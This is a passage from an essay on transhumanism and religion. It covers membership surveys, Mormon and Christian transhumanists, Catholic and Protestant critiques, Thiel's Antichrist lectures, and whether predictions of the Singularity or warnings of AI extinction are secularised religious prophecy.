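More and Yudkowsky are both atheists, but some transhumanists believe in God and can openly believe in providence. The World Transhumanist Association never excluded them. In the 2003 version of its FAQ, which Bostrom edited, the association rejected religious fanaticism, superstition and intolerance, but accepted that some kinds of religion were compatible with transhumanism.

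### How secular the movement was

The association asked its members about religion in 2003, 2005 and 2007. In 2012 Terasem, a small transhumanist religious movement, paid for a survey of anyone the organisers could reach online. Riccardo Campa, a sociologist in Kraków who took part in the transhumanist movement, reanalysed all four surveys in *Transumanesimo e religioni* (2026). His abstract dates the surveys from 1998, but the earliest he uses is from 2003.

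| | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | Members | Members | Members | Anyone online |
| Replies | 606 | 586 | 760 | 818 |
| Response rate | 26% | 36% | 20% | Unknown |
| Secular or not religious | 64% | 62% | 64% | 81% |
| Religious or spiritual | 26% | 24% | 31% | 18% |
| Other or don't know | 10% | 14% | 5% | Not offered |

In the three membership surveys, nearly two-thirds of respondents were atheists, agnostics, secular humanists or held another nontheistic philosophy. By comparison, the Pew Research Center found in 2007 that about 16% of American adults had no religion. In the 2007 membership survey, 9% of respondents were Christian, 5% called themselves spiritual, and 4% were Buddhist. About eight people gave their religion as "transhumanist".

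The Buddhists were few but prominent. James Hughes, who wrote up the surveys, was a former Buddhist monk, and Mike LaTorra, who won a board seat in 2009, was a Zen priest. LaTorra thought technology might provide a very long and pleasant existence, but because its satisfactions would still be temporary, he ranked it below nirvana.

Campa also finds it striking that 1% of the members were Jewish, since only 0.2% of the world's population is. But over two-fifths of the people who replied in 2007 lived in the United States, where about 2% of people are Jewish, so 1% is roughly what one would expect.

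The association also asked whether members expected progress "to result from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, grace, or redemption". Hughes (2007) reported in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that 93% said yes in 2005. He later reported that more than 90% said yes again in 2007, and that 90% denied that God sets clear limits on what people should do.

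In 2005, 24% of respondents were religious or spiritual, and at most 7% of all respondents did not say yes when asked whether progress would come from people. So at least about seven in ten of the believers, or 17% of all respondents, expected progress to come from people.

The answers don't show that most of the believers had given up on providence, because the question made them choose between God and human effort. Someone who thinks that God works through human effort has no good answer to it. The question also can't detect belief in a secular providence, because it presupposes progress and is only about the source, so an atheist who was certain that history must end well would have said yes.

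The 2012 survey came a little closer to testing for that belief. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) reports that when respondents were asked to predict the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% chose accelerating progress followed by the Singularity, and only 3.7% chose human extinction. But someone who thought extinction had a 30% chance might reasonably have picked another outcome as more likely, and someone could expect the Singularity without expecting it to go well.

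In 2007, almost a third of the association's members expected technology to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008) took this to mean that they were happily promoting a disaster, though some of them may have read "cataclysmic" as only "enormous". Either way, most members did not expect sudden and total change.

Campa gives more weight to the rise in religious members, from about a quarter in 2005 to nearly a third in 2007. The change is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. However, the increase came from people who would earlier have answered "none of the above" or "don't know", and the secular share did not fall. Campa thinks new options on the 2007 questionnaire, including "pantheist", "Mormon" and "transhumanist", contributed to the rise. Those three account for about three of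 the seven percentage points. The response rate also fell from 36% to 20%, so a different sort of member may have replied.

None of the four surveys used a random sample, so they can't show what share of transhumanists were religious. In 2007 the association had 4,642 members, and about 236 of them replied that they were religious or spiritual. The true share could have been anywhere from 5%, if every member who didn't reply was secular, to 89%, if all of them were religious or spiritual, though it is very unlikely to have been near either extreme.

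The 2012 survey has a worse problem, because Hank Pellissier, who ran it, found many of his respondents through the Facebook friends and Twitter followers of two well-known transhumanists. Its results therefore partly reflect those two men's social networks. None of the surveys sampled singularitarians separately.

The surveys show that more than a few believers belonged to the movement, and that respondents overall were far less religious than the American public. They support More's statement that most transhumanists identify with no religion, though his phrase "vast majority" overstates the share among the association's own members.

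### Why Mormons took to transhumanism

Lincoln Cannon and others founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006, and it affiliated with the World Transhumanist Association that year. It had 120 members at the end of 2010, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011), and Campa reports that it now has more than a thousand. In the 2010 survey, 77% belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest Mormon church, and 77% called themselves theists.

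Nearly a quarter of the members did not call themselves theists, although all of them supported an affirmation that describes technology as a means ordained by God. Some may have understood "God" as something that people could become.

Mormon doctrine makes this reading easier than it would be in most churches. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught in 1844 that human beings can become gods. Lorenzo Snow, the church's fifth president, summarized the idea in a couplet: God was once as people are now, and people may become as God is. Most Christians believe that God differs from people in kind, so no amount of improvement could turn a person into a god. A Mormon who accepts Snow's couplet sees the difference as one of development. Smith also taught that God has a body and that spirit is a fine sort of matter, so a Mormon has less reason than other Christians to think that there is some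 part of a person that engineers could never alter.

In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association listed four parallels between the Millennium, the thousand years of peace that many Christians expect, and the Singularity:

| | Millennium | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It is approaching, though some people ridicule it, and we should prepare | It is nearer than we expect, and we should study and reduce the risks |
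| Minds and bodies | People and animals may receive glorified bodies of various kinds | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics may enhance people and animals |
| Death | We may become immortal through a series of transfigurations | We may move to a new physical substrate and live indefinitely |
| Human work | We may transfigure and resurrect one another as religious rites | Our science may provide the means to enhance ourselves |

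The last row is the most unusual. Many Christians expect God to raise the dead without help, but these Mormons think he may leave the work to people, much as Fedorov believed.

The parallels show that the two hopes are alike, but they are no evidence that either will come true. A Mormon expects the Millennium to be good because God has promised it. Nobody has promised a good Singularity, which is presumably why only the Singularity column mentions risks. The association did not discuss this difference. A believer who decides that the two are the same event may assume that God has promised a good Singularity too.

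### The New God Argument

Cannon has tried to show that anyone who trusts in humanity's future should also believe in God. His New God Argument goes roughly like this:

- **Faith.** We should trust that humanity will become superhuman before it goes extinct.
- **Compassion.** A superhuman civilisation would have far more power to destroy than we have. It would probably have destroyed itself unless it was also more compassionate than we are.
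- **Creation.** Such a civilisation would probably create many worlds like those in its own past. If so, one of them probably created ours.
- **Conclusion.** If we trust in humanity's future, we should also trust that superhumans more compassionate than we are probably created our world. Cannon calls them God.

Cannon admits that his starting point is an act of trust, and he recommends it partly because people who have no hope of a great future are unlikely to build one. But a hope can be useful without being likely to come true. A woman with a dangerous illness may sensibly commit herself to a treatment that usually fails, without concluding that she will recover. A person can likewise work for a superhuman future while thinking it unlikely, and her work gives her no reason to believe anything about who made the world. More's practical optimism has a similar weakness, but he used it only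 to decide how to act.

In the argument about compassion, Cannon confuses kindness with restraint. Powerful beings must avoid destroying one another to survive, and they might do so out of compassion. But nuclear powers have so far done it largely out of fear, and a civilisation under a single ruler might do it through obedience. Cannon also needs these beings to be kind to much weaker creatures. Cooperating with one another does not guarantee that, since people cooperate in the billions and still farm chickens.

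The argument about creation is related to Bostrom's simulation argument, and its arithmetic is strong. If one civilisation in ten became superhuman and each of these created a thousand worlds like ours, there would be a hundred created worlds for every original one. If we can't tell which kind we live in, we should put the chance that ours was created at 100 in 101, or about 99%.

But the more compassionate the creators are, the less likely they seem to have made a world like this one. A civilisation far more powerful and compassionate than ours would have to know about the Black Death and choose to repeat it. Max More raised a similar objection about simulations when he spoke to the Mormon transhumanists in 2010. I think it is the most serious objection to Cannon's argument, because evidence for his premise that advanced civilisations are compassionate counts against his premise that they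 create worlds like ours.

Mormons have a better reply to the problem of suffering than most believers do. Smith taught that matter and minds have always existed, so God had to work with what was there. People who are going to become gods may also need to face real danger and make real choices. These ideas might explain why compassionate beings would make a world with hardship in it. It is harder to see how they explain the death of a two-year-old from plague, before she has made any real choices. If the creators are running a computer simulation, they also have much more control over their materials than Smith's God had.

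Many Christians would not accept the conclusion even if the argument worked. Superhumans more compassionate than we are might still be finite, quarrelsome and sometimes wrong, and they would presumably have creators of their own. Cannon can accept most of this, since Snow's couplet implies that God has a history.

The argument also cannot reassure anyone about AI, because Cannon assumes that humanity will survive. If he is right that there are many created worlds, some may well end badly, and nothing in the argument shows that ours won't.

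### Other religious transhumanists

The Christian Transhumanist Association began in the mid-2010s, and its members include Anglicans, evangelicals, Catholics, Baptists, Pentecostals and Mormons such as Cannon. They affirm that Christ calls them to help renew creation by working against illness, hunger, injustice and death. They trace this to early theologians such as Irenaeus and Athanasius, who taught that God became human so that people could share in his divinity. Some Catholics outside the association draw similar views from Teilhard de Chardin. One of them, the theologian Ilia Delio, wrote in 2014 that people take part in God when they take part in nature's push toward new possibilities.

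Others have started new religions. Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur, founded Terasem, whose members believe that death is optional and that God is technological. They record their memories and habits in computer files, hoping that someone will later reconstruct them from the files. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, founded the Turing Church. He hopes that future science will bring back the dead, and thinks that transhumanism can itself be a religion. Jordan (2006), in *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion*, considered how people might design such religions.

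These groups seem to have attracted few people. They matter here mainly because their members openly hold beliefs that critics think other transhumanists hold without admitting it.

### The religious case against rescue by technology

In *The Transhuman Heresy*, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2005) predicted that the traditional religions would try to suppress transhumanism because it threatens their power. In his pilot survey of 430 people, a third of the atheists and agnostics supported scanning and uploading minds, but so did 10–20% of the firm believers in God.

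The Catholic Church has mostly answered with arguments. Two Vatican departments published a note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, in January 2025. The International Theological Commission, which advises the church on theology, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* in March 2026. Pope Leo XIV then took up the subject in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Catholic Outlook's guide to the encyclical, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, explains that an encyclical has much more authority than a departmental note.

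**Grace.** Christians hold that only grace, the help that God gives freely, can save people from sin, which separates them from God and from one another. If this is right, technology could work perfectly and still not save anyone, because living for a thousand years would bring a person no closer to God than living for eighty. The commission calls the wish for earthly immortality a "presumption that is both naive and arrogant".

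The commission warns against resignation to weakness as well as against blind reliance on science. It also promises something much like what the transhumanists want, which its conclusion calls "the gift of divinisation". But it says people must receive this gift, and it criticises transhumanists for trying to generate themselves.

Many transhumanists could reply that they never asked technology for salvation. Someone can take a drug to stay healthy until 150 without expecting it to bring forgiveness for sins. The argument works better against someone like the young Yudkowsky, who hoped for an end to every evil he could list. Even then, it persuades only people who already believe in sin and grace, while an atheist would take it as a reason to expect no rescue.

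Campa objects that the commission misdescribed the movement. The movement's official aim was a much longer life, and according to the 2003 FAQ, living forever might be impossible. He concludes that only a minority sought technological immortality. But in the 2012 survey that he himself uses, 72% named immortality among their top ambitions, and 80% named radical life extension. Some of them may have used the word "immortality" loosely, but the commission's description seems to fit many transhumanists, though not their founding documents.

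**The body as a gift.** The commission writes that being a person is a gift that came before us and remains a task, not something we have built or acquired. The rabbi and philosopher Elliot Dorff makes the stricter claim that God owns our bodies and lends them to us for life, so we may not do whatever we like with them.

A gift usually belongs to the person who receives it, so someone given a house may repair the roof or add a room without insulting the giver. Dorff's version, in which the body is on loan, forbids more because a borrower has less freedom. Yet Jewish law requires people to heal the sick, and Catholics run hospitals, so neither tradition objects to interfering with the body as such. Both need to distinguish healing from redesign, and ageing is a hard case. If a drug clears damaged cells from a woman of seventy and she then lives to 120, her doctors have treated her much as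 they would for any other illness, but she has lived longer than almost anyone before her.

The argument is stronger against uploading. Christians expect God to raise the body as well as preserve the mind, and many of them would feel that life inside a computer lacked something God meant them to have. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters adds that the popular idea of the soul as a separate spiritual substance has little support in the Bible. He thinks a Christian can understand the soul as a person's relation to God, and Hughes argues that on this view a machine with a mind might also have a soul.

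Peters also rejects the complaint that transhumanists are "playing God". He thinks it comes more from the Greek story of Prometheus, who stole fire from jealous gods, than from the Bible. The God of Abraham does not lose power when people gain it, and Peters holds that God made people to be "created co-creators".

**Idolatry.** In the Bible, idolatry is worshipping something that people have made as though it were God. *Antiqua et nova* warned that AI could tempt people into this more easily than the old idols did, because the idols could not speak and AI at least seems to. It added that people who worship a machine built from human work are really worshipping humanity. A year later, the Vatican's theological commission similarly warned that people who put total trust in technology risk exchanging the "living God" for a "virtual God" (Mares 2026, *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing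 God*). The historian of religion Hava Tirosh-Samuelson has also accused transhumanism of idolatry, from a Jewish point of view.

Atheists have more reason to take this argument seriously than the other two, since even without God it warns against trusting a machine completely just because it is clever. Yudkowsky trusted the "Powers" in much this way in 1996, when he was sure that they would be ethical, and he later decided that this trust would have killed everyone. A deep atheist and a Catholic theologian can therefore agree that intelligence alone deserves no worship, though they disagree about whether anything else does.

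The charge does not fit every transhumanist. Max More told people to rely on no outside power, including machines, and a person who wants better medicine is not worshipping it. The pope seems to have been more careful about such differences than the commission. Campa notes that Leo compared transhumanism to an archipelago of separate islands in the same sea of assumptions. Leo also did not condemn building as such, since he contrasted the Tower of Babel, which people built to be self-sufficient, with the walls of Jerusalem, which Nehemiah rebuilt with God's help.

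### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Some Protestants make the more alarming accusation that transhumanists are helping the Antichrist, the figure whom many Christians expect to deceive and rule the world shortly before Christ returns. Hughes describes a retired minister, Tom Horn, who taught that Satan would use transhumanist technology to create hybrids of angels and humans. Hughes feared that such beliefs would lead to violence. He also thought that rich enthusiasts on the American right, such as Peter Thiel, might win some religious conservatives over to parts of the transhumanist programme.

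Thiel, a Christian and an early funder of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, has since turned the accusation around. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and The Guardian and The Washington Post reported on them from recordings. He said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

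Thiel had explained his reasoning that June in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. In the New Testament, sudden destruction comes when people are saying "peace and safety". Thiel thinks a would-be world ruler could no longer win power by offering marvellous inventions, because people have come to fear them. Such a ruler would instead talk constantly about the end of the world and offer to prevent it. The result would be a global government strong enough to halt technology everywhere, which Thiel fears at least as much as the disasters it is supposed to prevent.

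Apart from the Antichrist, this argument is close to More's objection to a ban on AI, and it deserves equal consideration. A government that could stop everyone on Earth from building a superintelligence could probably stop them from doing many other things. Yudkowsky would reply that he wants a treaty between existing states rather than a single ruler, though he admits that those states might have to bomb a country that broke the treaty.

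The description of Yudkowsky is wrong, however, because he wants to stop only one technology. He grew up angry at people who opposed nuclear power, and he still hopes scientists will make humans more intelligent. The possibility that a tyrant might exploit a fear also doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Terrorists exist, for example, even though governments have used terrorism as an excuse to take more power.

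Douthat made a more personal objection. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies, and Douthat suggested that a world ruler who wanted to control technology would find such software very useful. Thiel answered that this was obviously not what he thought he was doing, which may be true, but Yudkowsky would say the same about himself.

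Thiel's way of reading the Bible can give a Christian reason to fear AI just as easily as reason to fear the people who want to stop it. In the Book of Revelation, the beast's followers make an image of it that comes to life, speaks, and has everyone killed who will not worship it. *Antiqua et nova* cites that verse in warning about machines that seem to talk.

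## Is the Singularity a religious prophecy in secular form?

Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift true believers into the sky and leave everyone else to face a time of disasters. The American preacher Harold Camping announced that it would happen on 21 May 2011. Smith (2011), a lawyer who writes about bioethics, noticed that people were joking about Camping while *Time* and the *New York Times* treated the Singularity with respect. In *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in First Things, he asked whether the Singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". He pointed out that believers expect each event at a specific moment, and he thought both beliefs rested on faith.

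The Extropians had made the comparison much earlier. In December 1996 Forste complained to their list about discussion of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". The phrase "rapture of the nerds" seems to be slightly newer. Its earliest verifiable appearance in print is as "the Rapture for nerds" in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where a character uses it to mock people who have turned themselves into machine minds. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), a review of the novel, quoted the phrase. MacLeod may not have invented it. In an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere, but Stross couldn't remember where.

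In MacLeod's novel, the nerds are right and the Singularity happens. So comparing the Singularity to the Rapture can be apt even if the Singularity does occur.

### Likeness, descent and error

People who call the Singularity a religious prophecy may be making any of three claims:

- Predictions of the Singularity resemble religious prophecies.
- The people who make these predictions got the idea, directly or indirectly, from religion.
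- The predictions are therefore false, or it is irrational to believe them.

To show a resemblance, a scholar has to compare what the two groups say and should also check whether ordinary forecasts have the same features. Prophets often divide the future into stages, for example, but so do astronomers, who expect the sun to swell into a red giant and then shrink to a white dwarf. To show descent, a historian needs to know what people like Moravec and Kurzweil read and believed, or whether people from other religious cultures come up with different ideas. To show that the predictions are false, someone needs evidence about computers, brains and the goals machines might have.

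A prediction's resemblance to religious prophecy is no substitute for evidence about whether it is true. In the Book of Revelation, something like a great burning mountain falls into the sea. If an astronomer calculated that an asteroid was about to hit the Pacific, nobody should ignore her because her prediction resembled that passage.

An idea's religious origins don't make it false either. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. His faith may have made the idea attractive to him, but astronomers later found strong evidence for a hot, dense beginning. Believers gave much the same answer to Huxley's history of the gods, and an atheist who criticises the Singularity for its religious origins has to let singularitarians give that answer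 too.

A belief's origins can still matter when people have little other evidence. If a man is sure his brother will recover from an illness, and we learn that he would have been sure whatever the doctors said, his confidence is no evidence about the brother's health. We still have to look at the medical tests. Similarly, a religious upbringing might be a reason to discount how confident a singularitarian sounds, but we still have to assess the argument.

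In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot describes how warnings about AI resemble older prophecies but skips the question of whether they are true, concluding that they are "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as signs of ancient anxieties. But a government deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know whether the warnings are true, and it can't determine that from their resemblance to Revelation.

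### The scholars' comparisons

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, including 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, good people suffer because evil is powerful, but God will soon defeat it and set up a perfect kingdom where his people will live forever in glorious new bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil's books, people suffer because the body learns slowly, forgets and dies. Evolution replaces God as the rescuer by producing enormously intelligent machines and a virtual world in which people live on as software and can bring back the dead by simulating them. Geraci calls this outlook "Apocalyptic AI".

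The Singularity plainly resembles religious prophecy in many ways, and Kurzweil doesn't hide it. He has called the work a "spiritual quest", and Hughes mentions that *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke picture of Kurzweil as a street prophet of the End Times. The comparison is weaker where Geraci matches evil with the limits of the body, because Kurzweil wants to get rid of ageing and forgetfulness, as a doctor does, and has no Satan or wicked people to defeat.

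Geraci also argues for descent, calling such beliefs "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". His best evidence is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in trees, rocks and man-made objects, so a robot can have a spirit too. Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for the celebration of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. Geraci thinks these traditions helped the Japanese welcome robots into public life without the promise of an escape from the body.

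Geraci's comparison of Japan and the United States is the right kind of evidence, but there isn't much of it. The two countries differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci calls the research tentative and asks for more data. A better test would compare the conclusions of programmers from several religious backgrounds who had read the same technical arguments. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots.

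He leaves open whether the predictions are accurate. He wants the public to know about their religious content because popular science books influence what governments pay for. He had some evidence that people read these books, since 30% of the robot enthusiasts who answered his survey had read at least one. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the subject.

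In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) distinguishes transhumanists who want to improve people now, whom she considers straightforwardly secular, from those who hope for immortality in cyberspace, whose ideas she finds full of religious themes. She still argues that transhumanism as a whole functions as a religion, because its followers pursue perfection, want to end sickness and poverty, expect the future to be better than the past and seek to transcend the human condition. It also has leaders, important texts and a story about where history is going.

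She admits that the answer depends on how one defines religion. The features she lists would also fit a good deal of socialism, and many would fit the campaign to eradicate polio. Scholars also look for supernatural beings, prayer, and rituals that separate the sacred from the everyday, which the transhumanists mostly lacked. Tirosh-Samuelson expected them to develop rituals eventually. If "religion" means anything that gives people a purpose and a community, transhumanism may well qualify, but then calling it a religion is no criticism.

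Her historical evidence is mixed. She treats Julian Huxley as a founder, which makes the descent look direct, but More's movement seems to have owed him little. She also finds that Kurzweil resembles Fedorov, who wanted scientists to raise the dead, but admits that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology. Kurzweil could then resemble Fedorov without having been influenced by him, since two people who miss their dead fathers can independently hope to bring them back.

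In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, a modern prophet whose book *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) sold in enormous numbers. Jesus had said that "this generation" would not pass away before the end came. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, allowed about 40 years for a generation, and so expected the end by about 1988. He predicted the Rapture, then seven years of tribulation, then a thousand years of peace, and finally a new heaven and a new earth.

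Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The Singularity comes at the end of the fifth, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through matter until the whole universe is awake. Cole-Turner notes that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect radical changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know about in advance. They differ most in the role they give people. Lindsey leaves them almost nothing to do except accept Jesus, while Kurzweil expects them to build the first superhuman minds. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this difference, because in Kurzweil's account the machines soon take over the work.

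The timing is the most suspicious of these parallels. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, has said that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045, when he would be 97. This suggests he may want it to come in time for him, which is a reason to check his dates carefully but not to think the event will never happen.

Some comparisons are more strained. Carrico's blog Amor Mundi (2007) matched three traditional attributes of God with transhumanist hopes: perfect knowledge with superintelligence, unlimited power with greatly increased abilities, and perfect goodness with "Superabundance". The first two pairs are close, but having plenty of everything is not the same as being good.

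Religion and transhumanism may also resemble each other because they respond to the same wishes. The novelist David Brin took this view in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick, Bostrom and others, 1998). He put the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence, along with Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics and the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter. If people everywhere fear death and dislike being weak, they will probably keep imagining ways to escape both, using whatever they find powerful at the time. Shared wishes explain the resemblance at least as well as descent from religion does, and both explanations can be partly true.

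### Hughes's types of singularitarian

Hughes also thinks the Singularity is a form of millennialism, but he distinguishes several kinds. In his account, Kurzweil is the optimist who expects people and machines to merge and solve hunger and climate change. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, expects something closer to the *Terminator* films. John Smart, a futurist, expects a "global brain" that connects all minds, and openly compares it to Teilhard de Chardin's union with God. Hughes calls Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute "messianic" because they hoped to build a mind that would save humanity from dangerous ones. He describes this as a "semi-monastic endeavor" and a form of magical thinking.

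"Messianic" is apt in one respect, because the institute believed that a few programmers might decide everyone's fate. People should be wary of a theory that gives them such an important role. But a messiah is sent by God, while the institute expected no rescuer and thought it would have to do the engineering itself. The project may have been impossible, but it wasn't magical, because every step was meant to work by ordinary cause and effect.

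Hughes also writes that most singularitarians think technology will advance whatever people do, much as believers think prophecy will come true regardless. This description fits Kurzweil, who argues that the technological trends he identifies continued through wars and depressions. It fits the Singularity Institute less well, because the institute existed to change the outcome.

### The singularitarian reply

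Most singularitarians reject the comparison with the Rapture, some of them angrily. A blog post called "Rapture of the Nerds, Not" argued that the main differences were that people would cause the Singularity, nobody knew how it would turn out, and it would neither reward believers nor punish doubters. Hughes quotes a longer list of differences from Wikipedia, which he presumes a singularitarian added. It includes the absence of "insider privilege" and of "revenge against non-believers". In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the blogger Singularity Utopia (2011) argued that the comparison was backwards, because religion relies on supernatural powers while the Singularity is about "confidence in the powers of humans".

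Unlike the Rapture, the Singularity would be brought about by people, but this does not distinguish singularitarians from all religious believers. Like Fedorov, Mormon transhumanists think God may leave the resurrection to people. Confidence in human powers can also be blind. An investor who is certain that human ingenuity will make every one of his companies succeed is foolish, even though his belief is not supernatural.

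The reply about uncertainty works for people who did not think the outcome was settled, including two participants in the 1996 argument about "singularity-worship". Peter McCluskey, an Extropian, said the idea of the Singularity motivated him because one person might make the difference between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile beings. Sandberg guessed that about 95% of people would instead become passive for fear of getting it wrong.

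But Yudkowsky came close to thinking so. In the same thread he named questions that he thought nobody needed to study until after the Singularity, including whether it was a good thing and whether the Powers would be ethical. The only answers anyone needed for now, he wrote, were "Almost certainly", "of course" and "consider the alternative". He could see why it looked like "religious ecstasy" to the rest of the list.

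The strongest claim is that unbelievers have nothing to fear, though Hughes thinks Moravec is an exception. Moravec wrote that a being that "fails to keep up with its neighbors is likely to be eaten", and that this might often happen to people who stayed too long on Earth. Hughes reads this as damnation for latecomers and paradise for the elect. The picture is cruel, but survival in it depends on keeping up rather than on belief, so a sceptic who uploaded early for his health would survive while a devout singularitarian who couldn't afford to upload would not.

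### How well the comparison fits each person

The table compares what Kurzweil, Moravec and Yudkowsky have predicted with the main features of the Rapture and the events that follow it. Yudkowsky has two columns because he changed his mind in 2002.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Moravec | Yudkowsky before 2002 | Yudkowsky now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change is total and may come soon | Yes, by 2045 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if anyone builds a superintelligence |
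| It will come whatever people do | Nearly | Nearly | Nearly | No, a treaty could stop it |
| It will end well | By default | For those who leave Earth | "Almost certainly", in 1996 | No, almost everyone alive would die |
| The dead will return | Yes, by simulation | Yes, by simulation | Perhaps the frozen | Perhaps the frozen |
| Believers do better because they believe | No | No | No | No |
| Unbelievers suffer because they doubt | No | No | No | No |

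Kurzweil and Moravec fit the first four rows fairly well, and Kurzweil probably fits best because he is more hopeful for everybody. The young Yudkowsky fits them almost as well. Today's Yudkowsky fits little except the first row, which would also describe a scientist warning in 1983 that a nuclear war might destroy civilisation.

Nobody fits the last two rows, which matter a great deal to the comparison with the Rapture. Lindsey's Rapture is a judgement that takes the people who believe in Christ and leaves the rest. Without the judgement, all that remains is the hope for a perfect world that may come soon, which the Communist Party held as well as many religions.

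The table leaves out how people argue for their predictions, so we can't tell from the number of rows someone fits whether their belief rests on evidence or faith.

### Warnings of extinction

Several recent critics have extended the charge from the Singularity to AI safety. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle" of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a modern hope of spreading intelligence through the universe, and rationalism means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and use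 the danger of extinction to justify harmful or expensive projects.

This argument is mostly about descent, and part of it is plainly right. Some people moved from the Extropians list to SL4 and then to LessWrong. The link with eugenics is real for Huxley, who was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1964, but it is looser for later transhumanists. Hughes writes that almost all of them firmly support people's freedom to make their own reproductive choices. Even a close link would not show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, because someone can learn of a real danger from people with terrible politics.

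Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that could do anything, whatever the ancestry of the idea. Engineers test a system against its intended use, as they test a bridge by the loads it has to carry, and a system that could do anything has no such specification. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky also wants people not to build an all-purpose system, though he is far more afraid of what it would do.

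Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruism movement, replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that the acronym hides how much these groups disagree. More and Yudkowsky's quarrel over a ban on AI is a good example. A critic could fairly answer that the two still want much the same future. But More shares Yudkowsky's hopes without sharing his forecast, which makes it harder to say that a shared faith produced the warnings.

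In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues more broadly that technology has become the world's most powerful religion, with its own prophets, rituals, and stories of heaven and hell. He recommends an agnostic attitude to its promises, which is sensible advice and applies to reassurance as well as alarm. An agnostic would not accept that AI will kill everyone just because a famous researcher is certain, or that it won't just because the fear sounds religious. But she would still have to decide what precautions to take, if any.

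Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, does more to show that the predictions are wrong. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that Silicon Valley's leaders offer a kind of salvation by technology, including an escape from death, and he gives scientific reasons why much of what they promise won't happen. One of his main points is that exponential growth always runs into limits, so nobody can assume that computers will keep improving as Kurzweil's charts suggest.

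This is a good objection to Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence fills the universe. It is weaker against a warning about AI, because a machine doesn't have to improve forever to be dangerous. A quantity that doubles every year for ten years and then stops has still grown about a thousandfold. The danger depends on whether machines become able to overpower us before they reach their limit, and we can't infer that from the existence of a limit.

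People in AI safety have given other replies. In his 2007 essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky complained that journalists and bloggers mixed up accelerating change, the limit on prediction and the intelligence explosion. He thought this produced a vague story about nerds expecting something huge, which was easy to dismiss as a religion. He wanted critics to pick one of the three ideas and attack its premises. Others point to the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Two signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had spent their careers in mainstream neural network research, not among the Extropians. Their signatures make it less likely that the worry is only left over from transhumanism, though they don't prove that the risk is real.

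An extinction warning also lacks the new earth that believers in an apocalypse look forward to, because no one would survive to enjoy it. Critics answer that many people in AI safety expect something like paradise if AI turns out well, so their future still has a heaven and a hell. Some of them do see the future this way, and it may lead them to neglect the outcomes in between, such as machines that make most people somewhat richer and a few people very powerful.

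### What would count as religious thinking

It makes more sense to look at how people behave when the evidence goes against them than at how similar their predictions are. Singularity Weblog's *Irrational Certainty* (2011) appeared on the day Camping had predicted for the Rapture and asked whether predicting the Singularity was any different. When nothing happened, Camping said that the judgement had taken place spiritually and that the world would still end in October. The following year he admitted he had been wrong.

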